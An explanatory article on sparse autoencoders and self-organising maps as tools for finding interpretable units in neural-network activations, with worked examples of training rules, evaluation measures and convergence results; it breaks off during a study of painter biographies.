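# Sparse autoencoders and self-organising maps for extracting interpretable units from neural activations

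## What the methods look for in a layer's activations

Sparse autoencoders and self-organising maps are used in interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks have learned and how they produce their outputs. Both methods learn recurring patterns from a large collection of a layer's activations, the lists of numbers it produces, without anyone specifying in advance what to look for. A person, or now often a language model, then examines the inputs on which a pattern appears and tries to name it, for example "text in French" or "dog snouts". The self-organising map, which dates from the 1980s, assigns each list to a single pattern on a grid. The sparse autoencoder, which researchers began applying to language models in 2023, reconstructs each list as a sum of several patterns.

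### Layers, neurons and activation vectors

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. A common one is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides by hand what each number in a layer's output will represent.

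An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. A language model produces one at each layer for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the vector passed between layers has 768 numbers, so a text of a thousand tokens yields a thousand of these vectors at each layer.

A neuron is one coordinate of the vector, such as number 412, followed across all inputs. Whether it makes sense to ask what a coordinate means depends on the layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a function like the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which gives some reason to expect training to align meanings with individual coordinates. The vector that runs between the layers of a language model passes through no such function. If one rotated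 it and undid the rotation in the weights that read it, the network would have the same outputs but different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues therefore use the word "neuron" only in layers with a function like the ReLU.

### Why single neurons looked like a poor unit

Some neurons have a clear meaning. Early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, contain neurons that respond to curves and to little else. Neurons in language models have been harder to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single polysemantic neuron, one that responds to unrelated inputs such as academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers generated written explanations for the neurons of GPT-2. The explanations matched actual behaviour well (a correlation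 of 0.8 or more) for over a thousand neurons but failed for the vast majority.

If neurons are the wrong thing to name, the usual alternative is the "feature", a property that the network itself represents, whether or not anyone has found it. A concept, by contrast, is a property that people name, usually by labelling data. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes neurons as architectural coordinates and features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses. Features are hard to define. Elhage and colleagues tried several definitions and tentatively settled on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, which they admit is slightly circular. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that a feature's activity should predict the concept and that changing this activity should change the network's behaviour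 accordingly. The methods extract only units, and showing that a unit matches a feature takes further evidence.

According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because a layer has more features to represent than it has neurons. Suppose that each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors, and that the vector for an input is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A space of *d* dimensions holds only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *d*. A layer can represent the extra features by using nearly perpendicular directions, although reading one feature then picks up a little of the others. This interference is small if most features are absent most of the time.

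In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, two yes/no features stored in one number. Let each feature be present with probability *p*, independently, and store them as *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A later layer can read the first feature as the positive part of *h* and the second as the positive part of −*h*. This reading fails only when both features are present, because *h* is then zero and both look absent. With *p* = 0.01, that happens on one input in ten thousand, and the reading accounts for about 99 per cent of each feature's variance. A linear reading accounts for at most half, however rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn similar arrangements in training. Given five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features when the features were dense. At 80 per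 cent sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposites, and at 90 per cent it stored all five, as a pentagon.

A layer that represents more features than it has neurons will have polysemantic neurons, but polysemanticity can also arise without this crowding. Shi and colleagues take two features, each aligned with its own neuron, and rotate both by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the two directions are still perpendicular and two neurons are enough to represent them. Polysemantic units also appear in small models with spare capacity. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a real trained model comes from crowding and how much from causes like these. The premise that neurons make a poor unit is also now in dispute, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced a language model's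 behaviour to sets of neurons as small as the sets of sparse-autoencoder units that do the same job.

### One form for all the methods

Suppose a researcher collects *n* activation vectors of *d* numbers each and stacks them as the rows of a table A. The methods all look for two other tables whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ ZD

The table D is the dictionary. It has *k* rows of *d* numbers, and each row is an atom, a pattern that can be used again and again. Each row of Z is a code: the weights that say how much of each atom goes into rebuilding one activation vector. For a single vector **a** this reads

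**a** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₖ**d**ₖ

where closeness means a small sum of squared differences. Some methods also add a constant vector, such as the mean of the data. The approach descends from work by Olshausen and Field in the 1990s, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) remarks on a reversal since then. Dictionary learning originally treated biological neurons as the sparse causes behind natural images, whereas interpretability researchers treat the neurons as the data and look for sparse causes behind them.

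*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that k-means, principal component analysis, non-negative factorisation and the sparse autoencoder all fit this form and differ in the constraint they put on Z and D. The paper does not cover the self-organising map, but a trained map also fits this form.

| Method | Weights in the code | Atoms |
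|---|---|---|
| k-means | one weight of 1, all others 0 | means of groups of vectors |
| Self-organising map | one weight of 1, all others 0 | prototypes on a grid, similar ones close together |
| Principal component analysis | positive or negative, generally none of them 0 | at most *d*, mutually perpendicular |
| Non-negative factorisation | 0 or positive | entries 0 or positive |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0 or positive, only a few above 0 | usually many more than *d*, free to overlap |

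The four activation vectors (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 2) illustrate the constraints. One can think of them as the four combinations of two yes/no features, where one feature adds (4, 0) to the vector and the other adds (0, 2).

The k-means algorithm has three steps:

1. Choose *k* starting prototypes, for example *k* of the activation vectors at random.
2. Assign every activation vector to its nearest prototype.
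3. Move each prototype to the mean of the vectors assigned to it, and return to step 2 until the assignments stop changing.

With *k* = 2 and starting prototypes (0, 0) and (4, 2), the algorithm puts the two left-hand points in one group and the two right-hand points in the other, and stops with prototypes (0, 1) and (4, 1). These prototypes capture the stronger feature but average out the weaker one. With starting prototypes (0, 0) and (0, 2), the algorithm stops at (2, 0) and (2, 2), which fit the points much worse, and further rounds would not improve them. Practitioners therefore run k-means from several starts and keep the best result.

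A self-organising map also represents each vector by one prototype, which belongs to the best-matching node on a grid. Training moves that prototype towards the vector and moves the prototypes of neighbouring nodes with it, so nearby nodes end up with similar prototypes. Training a two-by-two map could place one node on each of the four points, with adjacent nodes differing in a single feature. Plain k-means cannot show this arrangement because it has no grid.

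Principal component analysis starts by subtracting the mean, here (2, 1). It then computes the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together, and takes as atoms the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These are the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. The weight on an atom is the projection of the centred vector onto it. In the example the variances are 4 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical, so the first atom is horizontal and accounts for 80 per cent of the variance. No other choice of the same number of atoms gives a smaller squared error, but a small error does not ensure that the atoms are meaningful. If the two features had been equally strong, any pair of perpendicular axes would have fitted as well as the true pair, and the method could not have identified the pair that a person could name. It also cannot return more atoms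 than there are dimensions, so it could not list all the features of a layer in superposition. Fel and colleagues add that a property present in every input, like the dog's head in a set of dog photographs, contributes no variance and may be missing from the atoms.

Non-negative factorisation represents each activation vector as a sum of non-negative atoms, without subtracting any, which tends to make the code moderately sparse. It needs activations that are never negative, such as those after a ReLU. On the four points it can find the atoms (4, 0) and (0, 2), with weights of 0 or 1. A sparse autoencoder can find the same two atoms, but its atoms may contain negative numbers, so it also works on layers without a ReLU. It limits the number of atoms in use with either a penalty or a fixed quota. A small network learns to compute the code directly from the activation vector. The hidden elements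 of that network are called latents, and their number is the width.

Each constraint is a guess about how the network stores information. K-means, for example, will divide a layer's activations into groups whether or not they naturally form any. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that the output of sparse dictionaries likewise reflects the tool's assumptions as well as the network's behaviour.

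### Ten features, 1,024 combinations

The choice between one atom and a sum of atoms matters more as the number of features grows. A layer that represents ten independent yes/no features, each adding its own direction to the activation vector when present, can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. An additive dictionary rebuilds all of them from ten atoms. A method that allows only one atom per vector can represent feature 3 together with feature 7 only if it has a prototype for exactly that combination, so representing every combination exactly may take 1,024 prototypes.

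Fewer prototypes give an approximation. If each feature is present half the time and the ten directions are perpendicular and equally long, 32 prototypes can separate the combinations of five features and average over the other five, which keeps half of the variation. Separating one more feature this way doubles the number of prototypes and keeps another tenth of the variation.

A self-organising map of 32 by 32 nodes has 1,024 nodes, one for each combination of ten on/off features. Each combination has ten others that differ from it in a single feature, but a node inside a square grid has only four direct neighbours, or eight counting diagonals, so the map can't place all such pairs next to each other.

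Even when features are sparse, the one-atom methods need many atoms because they use a separate one for each combination of features. If at most two of the ten features occur together, there are still 56 combinations. With a thousand features and at most three at a time, there are more than 166 million, whereas an additive dictionary needs only a thousand atoms. A token of text plausibly has several properties at once, such as its language, its grammatical role and the topic of the passage. This is the main reason to expect an additive dictionary to suit language models.

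Prototypes have the advantage when inputs fall into separate groups. Ten mutually exclusive kinds of input need only ten prototypes, each a typical member of its kind. An additive dictionary may rebuild the data perfectly and still miss the groups. Suppose three groups of vectors lie around (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). A single atom, (1, 1), rebuilds them all with weights near 1, 2 and 3, so the three kinds of input appear only as three strengths of one unit. K-means with *k* = 3 and a good initialisation returns the three groups. Similarly, mixtures of a few atoms can rebuild many groups in a low-dimensional space without any atom representing a single group.

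Real activations show some of this trade-off. Fel and colleagues applied three of the methods to the penultimate layers of three image classifiers, using ten classes of the ImageNet photograph collection and 16,000 images per class. For one classifier, ResNet50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for principal components, 0.57 for non-negative factorisation and 0.66 for k-means. They also reran each method on different subsets of the data and measured how far the atoms moved. On this measure the order reversed, with k-means atoms moving least (0.08), followed by those from non-negative factorisation (0.14) and principal components (0.38). A prototype also stays close to vectors that the network actually produces, which a sum of atoms may not.

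### Four measures

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the reconstruction keeps:

explained variance = 1 − (sum of ‖**a** − **â**‖²) / (sum of ‖**a** − **ā**‖²)

Here **â** is the reconstruction of **a**, and **ā** is the mean of the activation vectors. Some papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is one minus the fraction explained. For the four points above, the squared distances from the mean add up to 20. The better k-means solution has a total squared error of 4, so it explains 0.8 of the variance. The worse one has an error of 16 and explains 0.2, and the additive dictionary with two atoms explains all of it.

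The formula counts all variation equally, whether or not the network uses it. Shi and colleagues report a case from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which the direction of greatest variance at one site had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token position, although an ordinary sparse autoencoder had given it 593 latents. A component with little of the variance can also have a large effect. In experiments by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), one component held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance of a typical concept's vector. Swapping it for the matching component of another concept brought that other concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest of the vector did so in 5 per cent.

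L0 is the average number of atoms in use on one activation vector:

L0 = (number of non-zero weights in Z) / *n*

In the additive solution for the four points, the codes use 0, 1, 1 and 2 atoms, so the average, L0, is 1. K-means also has an L0 of 1, by construction, but its reconstruction is worse with the same number of atoms. An L0 of 50 could mean that the same fifty latents are active on every token or that each token has its own fifty, and only the second kind of code helps tell inputs apart. A low L0 also doesn't show that the number of active latents matches the number of features present.

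Loss recovered tests the reconstruction on the network itself. A language model's loss is the average of −log(probability it gave to the token that actually came next), so lower is better. One measures the loss of the intact network, then the loss with the layer's activations replaced by their reconstructions, then the loss with the activations wiped out:

loss recovered = (loss when wiped out − loss with reconstruction) / (loss when wiped out − loss when intact)

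Suppose the intact network has a loss of 3.0, the reconstruction raises it to 3.35, and setting the activations to zero raises it to 10.0. The score is then 6.65 / 7 = 0.95. Other researchers set the activations to their mean instead, which does less damage. If that raises the loss only to 6.5, the same reconstruction scores 3.15 / 3.5 = 0.90. Shi and colleagues warn against comparing scores across the two conventions. A high score can also hide a serious loss of ability. In this example the score is 0.95, but an increase of 0.35 in the loss, measured in natural logarithms, means that the network typically gives the correct next token about 30 per cent less probability than before. And because the score is an average over ordinary text, it does not show which abilities were lost, and a skill that matters on one token in a hundred thousand could vanish without noticeably changing the score.

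The automated interpretability score is the only one of the four that concerns meaning. A language model reads examples on which a unit is active and writes a description. A model then gets the description and some fresh examples and has to predict where the unit is active. One version of the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strength, as in the figure of 0.8 for GPT-2's neurons. A simpler version counts correct guesses:

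score = (correct guesses) / (all guesses)

A judge who correctly classifies eight of ten active examples and nine of ten inactive ones scores 17 / 20 = 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The score depends heavily on the choice of examples. A unit that responds most strongly to citations and more weakly to Korean text will seem to respond only to citations if all the active examples come from the top of its range. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, saw this in a related test, where neurons did about as well as learned units on their strongest activations but noticeably worse on examples from the whole range. The score also depends on the proportion of active examples in the test set. If the unit in the example above were active on one snippet of text in a thousand, the same judge working through 10,000 snippets would flag 8 of the 10 active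 ones and 999 of the inactive ones. The unit would be active on fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged snippets, yet the score would rise to 0.90, because nearly all the correct guesses would be rejections of inactive snippets. Even a description that perfectly predicts when a unit is active doesn't show whether the network uses the unit for anything.

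## How a self-organising map is trained on activations

Teuvo Kohonen devised the self-organising map as a model of ordered maps in the brain, such as the one in the auditory cortex that arranges cells by pitch. In *Self-Organized Formation of Topologically Correct Feature Maps* (1982), he started with a square grid of nodes, each with a random prototype. For each input, he picked the node whose prototype had the largest dot product with the input (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). He then added a small multiple of the input to the prototypes of that node and its eight nearest neighbours, and rescaled those prototypes to length one. After several thousand inputs, neighbouring nodes had similar prototypes across the whole grid.

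In another experiment, ten nodes in a row received pure tones through a bank of filters. The frequency each node responded to most strongly rose along the row in one run, except at the last node, and fell in another. The direction is random, and a square map can settle in any of eight equivalent orientations. A node's position therefore has no meaning by itself, and the top left corners of two separately trained maps are not comparable.

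### The standard rule

Kohonen gave a fuller account in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* in 1990. The form now in general use, which Kohonen (2013), in *Essentials of the self-organizing map*, sets out, picks the node by Euclidean distance. Applied to a neural network, it goes as follows:

1. Run the network on many inputs, record one layer's activation vectors and put them on a common scale.
2. Lay out a grid of nodes and give each a starting prototype, with as many numbers as an activation vector.
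3. Take one activation vector **x** and find the best-matching node *c*, the one whose prototype is closest to **x**.
4. Move every prototype towards **x**, that of node *c* the most and the others less the further they lie from *c* on the grid.
5. Reduce the learning rate and the neighbourhood radius a little, and return to step 3 with another vector.

Step 4 applies this update to every node *i*:

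**m**ᵢ ← **m**ᵢ + α · exp(−*d*(*c*, *i*)² / 2σ²) · (**x** − **m**ᵢ)

Here **m**ᵢ is the prototype of node *i*, α is the learning rate and σ is the neighbourhood radius. The distance *d*(*c*, *i*) is measured on the grid, so it is 1 for direct neighbours however different their prototypes are. The formula in *Analysis of functional neural codes of deep learning models* (Lee and Vijayan, 2023) instead uses the distance between the input and the winning prototype. This is presumably a slip, because every prototype would then move by the same fraction and no order could form.

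Suppose three nodes in a line have the prototypes (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the input is (1.2, 0.9). The squared distances to the input are 2.25, 0.85 and 1.45, so the middle node is the best match. With a learning rate of 0.5, its prototype moves halfway to the input. The outer nodes are one grid step from the middle node. With a radius of 1, their factor is exp(−1/2) ≈ 0.61, so their prototypes move about 30 per cent of the way to the input. With a radius of 0.1, the factor is exp(−50), so their prototypes effectively don't move.

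| Node | Before | After, radius 1 | After, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (0, 0) | (0.36, 0.27) | (0, 0) |
| Middle | (1, 0) | (1.1, 0.45) | (1.1, 0.45) |
| Right | (2, 0) | (1.76, 0.27) | (2, 0) |

The last column is a step of online k-means, the version of k-means that handles one vector at a time. If the learning rate is 1/*n* for the *n*th vector that a node receives, the update becomes

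**m** ← ((*n* − 1)**m** + **x**) / *n*

which keeps the prototype at the mean of the vectors assigned to it so far. Cottrell, Fort and Pagès (2007), in *Theoretical Aspects of the SOM Algorithm*, treat this zero-neighbour case as the limit of the map when the neighbourhood shrinks to nothing.

The simplest map has a single node, which is the best match for every vector. The grid distance is always 0, so the radius has no effect. With a learning rate of 1/*t* at step *t*, the first vector replaces the starting prototype, and after each step the prototype is the mean of all the vectors seen so far. Other schedules also lead to the mean of the data if the learning rates have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum. With a constant rate, the prototype fluctuates around the mean indefinitely, and at α = 0.1 its variance is about 5 per cent of the variance of the data. Even a perfectly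 trained one-node map has an explained variance of zero, because its reconstruction is the mean, which is also the baseline in the formula.

### The batch version

One can also update all the prototypes at once. Assign every activation vector to its best-matching node, let *n*ⱼ be the number of vectors at node *j* and **x̄**ⱼ their mean, and set

**m**ᵢ = (Σⱼ *n*ⱼ *h*ⱼᵢ **x̄**ⱼ) / (Σⱼ *n*ⱼ *h*ⱼᵢ), with *h*ⱼᵢ = exp(−*d*(*j*, *i*)² / 2σ²)

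Each prototype becomes a weighted mean of the vectors at its own node and at nearby nodes. Training alternates between assigning vectors to nodes and updating the prototypes until the prototypes stop changing, usually after a few to a few dozen rounds. Kohonen recommends only this version for practical work, because it has no learning rate to choose and converges about ten times faster. Without the contribution from nearby nodes, the method is ordinary k-means, which *On the use of self-organizing maps to accelerate vector quantization* calls the Forgy algorithm.

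The neighbourhood lowers the variance a map explains. In the earlier example of the four points (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 2), k-means explained 0.8 of the variance with the prototypes (0, 1) and (4, 1). If a map has two adjacent nodes and the same assignment of points, the batch formula with a radius of 1 moves the prototypes to (1.51, 1) and (2.49, 1), where they stay, and the explained variance is 0.34. At a radius of 0.5 they settle at about (0.48, 1) and (3.52, 1) and explain 0.75. Two maps of the same layer can therefore differ a good deal in explained variance just because their training stopped at different radii.

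### Reducing a layer to one vector

The map needs one vector per input, but many layers produce more than one. A convolutional layer, the usual kind in image classifiers, applies each filter at every position of the image, so it produces a grid of numbers for each filter, or channel. An early stage of the classifier ResNet18 has 64 channels of 56 by 56 positions, or 200,704 numbers for one image.

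*Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps* (d'Aquin, 2023) flattens these into one long vector, which keeps all the information but makes the distance between two images depend on where a feature appears. For example, a channel with four positions that responds to a dog's ear might give (1, 0, 0, 0) for an ear in the first position, (0, 0, 0, 1) for an ear in the last, and (0, 0, 0, 0) for no ear. The squared distance between the two ear vectors is 2, but each is only 1 from the vector for the image without an ear. Kohonen similarly warns against using raw images as inputs, because shifts, rotations and changes of size make direct comparison useless.

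Averaging each channel over its positions removes the problem but also discards all information about where the channel responded. As a compromise, Lee and Vijayan described each channel by its maximum, mean, standard deviation and centre of mass, which reduces the ResNet18 stage to 256 numbers. The maximum preserves a strong response at a single position, which the mean would dilute.

A recurrent layer reads a sequence step by step and produces a vector at each step. d'Aquin averaged these vectors, which loses the order of the steps and reduces a property present on one word in two hundred to a two-hundredth of its strength. With a language model, training the map on the vectors of single tokens avoids this, but each text then corresponds to many nodes instead of one. These choices are made before training and limit which concepts the map can separate.

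### Scale and distance

Euclidean distance gives most weight to the coordinates that vary most. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and the others have a standard deviation of 1, it contributes as much as a hundred of the others to the average squared distance between two vectors. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance prevents this, though it also magnifies coordinates whose small variation is noise.

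Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, ignores their lengths. It suits layers where the direction of the vector carries the meaning and its length mostly reflects strength. But groups of vectors around (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), which a Euclidean map can separate, coincide under cosine distance. If all vectors and prototypes have length one, the choice makes no difference, since

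‖**x** − **m**‖² = 2 − 2 **x**·**m**

and the nearest prototype is also the one with the largest dot product. Jodelet, Gripon and Hagiwara (2019), in *Transfer Learning with Sparse Associative Memories*, used this to speed up maps trained on the activations of the image classifier VGG-16, and found that scaling the vectors to length one had no significant effect on their accuracy. Some studies pick the best-matching node by cosine distance and then apply the ordinary update to unscaled vectors. Long vectors then pull harder on a prototype than short ones, so length still affects the result.

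### Grid size, shape and edges

A map with more nodes gives finer distinctions but has fewer vectors per node. Kohonen describes typical maps as having a few dozen to a few hundred nodes, suggests about 50 vectors per node as a very coarse rule, and leaves the exact size to trial and error. By that rule, a map of 20 by 20 nodes needs about 20,000 activation vectors.

A single map assigns each activation vector to only one prototype, so it needs many nodes to represent combinations of features. Jodelet and colleagues instead cut each vector into pieces and trained a separate map on each piece. With *k* maps of *N* nodes each, the combined code can take *N*ᵏ values. In a test on dog breeds, 64 maps of 100 nodes gave better accuracy than 32 maps of 256, despite having fewer nodes in total. One drawback for interpretation is that a feature spread over many coordinates is split across several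 pieces, and there may be no single node that corresponds to it.

Kohonen recommends a hexagonal grid, in which every inner node has six equally distant neighbours. He also recommends making the grid oblong, with sides that match the spread of the data along its two leading principal components. A square grid has to stretch or fold to cover data that spread much further in one direction, and it converges less reliably.

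Nodes at the edge of the grid have neighbours on one side only, so their prototypes are less regularly spaced. One remedy, used by Lee and Vijayan, is to join opposite edges, which turns the grid into a torus. On a grid 20 nodes wide, the first and last columns are then one step apart instead of 19. A torus suits cyclic data, but in data with two opposite extremes, nothing corresponds to the join. Kohonen observes that spacing on toroidal maps is still irregular near the extremes of the data.

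### Radius, decay and starting prototypes

The radius has the largest influence on the order of the map. A wide radius makes distant nodes move together, so large regions of the grid become ordered first. A narrower one then lets each node specialise. In 1982, Kohonen found that extending the update to a second ring of 16 nodes, at a quarter of the strength, ordered the map faster and more reliably but perhaps gave a worse final result. He later advised starting with a radius of about half the diameter of the grid, reducing it over roughly a thousand steps, and then continuing for about ten times as long to settle the prototypes.

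He also warns against letting the radius reach zero, and recommends a final value above half the spacing between nodes. Khacef, Rodriguez and Miramond (2020), in *Improving Self-Organizing Maps with Unsupervised Feature Extraction*, went far below that, shrinking the radius exponentially from 10 to 0.01. Halfway through training the radius was about 0.32. At that radius, a direct neighbour of the best-matching node moves less than 1 per cent as far towards the input as the best-matching node would from the same distance, so the second half of training was practically k-means started from an ordered arrangement.

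The effect of a decay schedule depends on its final value as well as its shape. Jodelet and colleagues multiply both the learning rate and the radius by either 1 − *t*/*E* or exp(−*t*/*E*), where *t* is the number of passes through the data so far and *E* is the total. The first factor falls to 0 and the second only to 0.37. From a starting radius of 10, the linear schedule would end at 0, where training becomes k-means, and the exponential one at 3.7, where neighbouring nodes still move almost together.

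The neighbourhood can also have a shape other than a bell curve. A simple option moves all nodes within the radius equally and leaves the rest unchanged. The "Mexican hat", which d'Aquin used, is positive near the best-matching node and negative further out, so nodes at a middle distance move away from the input.

A map can be trained from random starting prototypes, but much of the training then goes into ordering them. Linear initialisation spaces the prototypes evenly on the plane of the two leading principal components, which according to Kohonen can speed up convergence by orders of magnitude. On the four points above, it would place a two-node map along the horizontal axis, avoiding the poor solution that k-means reaches when it starts from (0, 0) and (0, 2). Linear initialisation also makes repeated runs more alike, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that the data determine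 the map.

### Quantisation error and topographic error

Two measures describe the finished map. The quantisation error is the average distance from an activation vector to the prototype of its best-matching node:

quantisation error = (1/*n*) Σ ‖**x** − **m**꜀‖

In the worked step, the distance from the input to the middle prototype fell from 0.92 to 0.46. The topographic error is the share of activation vectors whose best and second-best nodes are not neighbours on the grid. *A Survey and Implementation of Performance Metrics for Self-Organized Maps* (Forest, Azzag and colleagues, 2020) gives both formulas and about a dozen other measures.

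The quantisation error can be zero while the topographic error is 1. When four nodes in a row sit exactly on the four points, in the order (0, 0), (0, 2), (4, 2), (4, 0), both errors are zero, because each point's second-best node is across the short side of the rectangle and adjacent to its best node in the row. In the order (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 2), (4, 2), the quantisation error is still zero, but each point's best and second-best nodes are two steps apart in the row, so the topographic error is 1.

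When there are more data points than nodes, lowering one error often raises the other. Forest and colleagues reproduce an example in which a row of nodes represents a flat, elongated stripe of points. A straight row keeps the order but leaves the points near the long edges far from any prototype. A row that winds from side to side comes closer to all the points, but its bends bring together nodes that are far apart in the row. The same problem arises when a two-dimensional grid is fitted to a layer with hundreds of dimensions. A combined error favours a compromise. It is the distance from a data point to its best prototype plus the length of the path along the grid from that prototype to the second-best one.

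Neither error determines how large a map should be. Adding nodes lowers the quantisation error, which could reach zero if the map had a node for every activation vector. *Application of Visual Clustering Properties of Self Organizing Map (2012)* cautions that a very low quantisation error may be a sign of overfitting. Measuring the error on vectors not used in training gives a fairer figure.

Combining prototypes after training can also reduce the reconstruction error. Kohonen found that a weighted sum of a few best-matching prototypes, with non-negative weights fitted by least squares, represents an input more accurately than a single prototype. This gives the map an additive code like that of a sparse autoencoder, although each prototype was trained to represent inputs on its own.

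### What mathematicians have proved

The strongest results apply when the inputs are single numbers and the nodes form a line. Marie Cottrell and Jean-Claude Fort proved in 1987, for evenly distributed inputs and the simplest neighbourhood, that the prototypes end up in rising or falling order and then converge. Erwin, Obermayer and Schulten (1992), in *Self-organizing maps*, extended the proof of ordering to any neighbourhood function that decreases with grid distance. Cottrell and colleagues point out a gap even in this case. Ordering is certain with a constant learning rate, but convergence to a fixed state requires a shrinking rate, and nobody had proved that ordering is certain under that condition. All these theorems also assume a fixed neighbourhood radius, whereas in practice the radius shrinks during training.

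Much less is known about ordering when the inputs have many dimensions, as activation vectors do. For two-dimensional inputs and a square grid in which each node interacts with its eight neighbours, the map has a nonzero probability of losing its order after reaching it. Simulations nearly always end in a stable ordered map, but this has not been proved.

Suppose a map is stable on some data, and we add independent directions in which the data vary only slightly. Cottrell and colleagues report a proof that the old arrangement remains stable, with every prototype at the mean in the new directions. A feature with little variance may therefore leave no trace in the prototypes, even if the network relies on it.

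K-means has a cost function, the total squared distance to the nearest prototype, and each round lowers it or leaves it unchanged. The usual map has none in general. Erwin and colleagues proved that for continuously distributed inputs no single function exists whose downhill direction is the average update, even with nodes in a line. Heskes and Kappen (1993), in *Error potentials for self-organization*, traced the trouble to a mismatch: the rule picks the node with the nearest prototype, but the update reduces the errors of the neighbouring nodes as well. Their variant uses the same weighted error for both. It picks the node *i* with the smallest

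*e*ᵢ = ½ Σⱼ *h*ᵢⱼ ‖**x** − **m**ⱼ‖²

and then updates as before. The average of this smallest error is a proper cost function, and training follows its slope downhill.

The two rules can select different nodes. In the worked step with a radius of 1, if each node's weights *h* are scaled to add up to one, the weighted squared errors of the three nodes are about 1.70, 1.40 and 1.30 (leaving out the factor ½). Heskes and Kappen's rule therefore selects the right-hand node, while the usual rule selects the middle one. Heskes and Kappen's rule also needs extra computation for every input, in proportion to the number of neighbours each node has.

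A cost function also helps explain why a wide radius is useful at the start. Heskes and Kappen studied three nodes in a line with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. When neighbours interacted only weakly, the cost function had six minima, two for the ordered arrangements and four for tangled ones in which training could get stuck. Once the interaction was strong enough, the tangled minima disappeared.

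For a finite set of activation vectors and a fixed radius, the usual rule locally follows the slope of a cost function called the distortion, as long as no vector lies exactly halfway between two prototypes. The distortion is the squared error summed over all nodes with neighbourhood weights. Forest and colleagues call it the loss that the algorithm minimises, which is only approximately true. Rynkiewicz (2008), in *Self Organizing Map algorithm and distortion measure*, proved that as the amount of data grows, the maps with the least distortion approach a limit that generally differs from the states where the usual rule settles. The standard algorithm is not guaranteed to improve any single number during training, so users need the two errors above to compare runs.

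### Maps against k-means

With the same number of prototypes, the best k-means solution has a squared error at least as low as any map's, because k-means minimises that error without a grid constraint. A map could still match labelled classes better if its ordered start helps it avoid poor solutions, or if updating neighbouring nodes together helps it represent sparse regions. Khacef and colleagues cite earlier work in which maps represented overlapping clusters better than k-means.

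On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a map trained on the features of a sparse convolutional autoencoder classified 96.9 per cent of the test images correctly. Five combinations of an autoencoder with k-means, listed for comparison, reached 81.2 to 83.2 per cent. However, the k-means results come from other papers and other autoencoders, so the features differed as well as the clustering method. The map also had 256 nodes, each assigned a digit using labels for 1 per cent of the training images. The same map applied to raw pixels, without an autoencoder, already scored 90.9 per cent.

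The number of nodes strongly affects the results of such tests. In Khacef and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose as the map grew, and Forest and colleagues note that purity, the share of inputs that belong to the majority class of their node, reaches 1 when every input has its own node. A map with 256 nodes can have a dozen or more for each digit, covering different styles of handwriting, which a method limited to ten clusters cannot do. To show that the grid accounts for the difference, one would have to run k-means with 256 prototypes on the same features and name its clusters using the same labels.

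## What self-organising maps have shown about trained networks

Most researchers who train a self-organising map on a network's activations want to know which layers distinguish a labelled concept. The map learns without labels, and the researcher then checks where the labelled inputs fall on it. The evidence so far comes mainly from image classifiers and small text classifiers.

### Painters and museums

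d'Aquin trained a small recurrent network to predict from a painter's biography whether any major museum shows the painter's work. The biographies came from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of painter, the network was right 72.6 per cent of the time. It had an embedding layer, which turns words into vectors, then a recurrent layer, then a fully connected layer just before the output. d'Aquin trained a separate map of 15 by 15 nodes for each layer, using cosine distance and a radius of 8. These settings came from preliminary tests and stayed fixed.

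Each map yields a base distribution, the share of all painters that land on each node. Running only the French painters through the same map yields a second distribution. If the layer treats French painters like any others, the two should be similar. d'Aquin measured the difference by relative entropy:

D = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

*p*ᵢ is the share of the concept's examples that land on node *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the share of all examples that do. *D* is zero when the two distributions are identical. If all painters are spread evenly over the map and the French ones are spread evenly over half of it, *D* is ln 2, or about 0.69.

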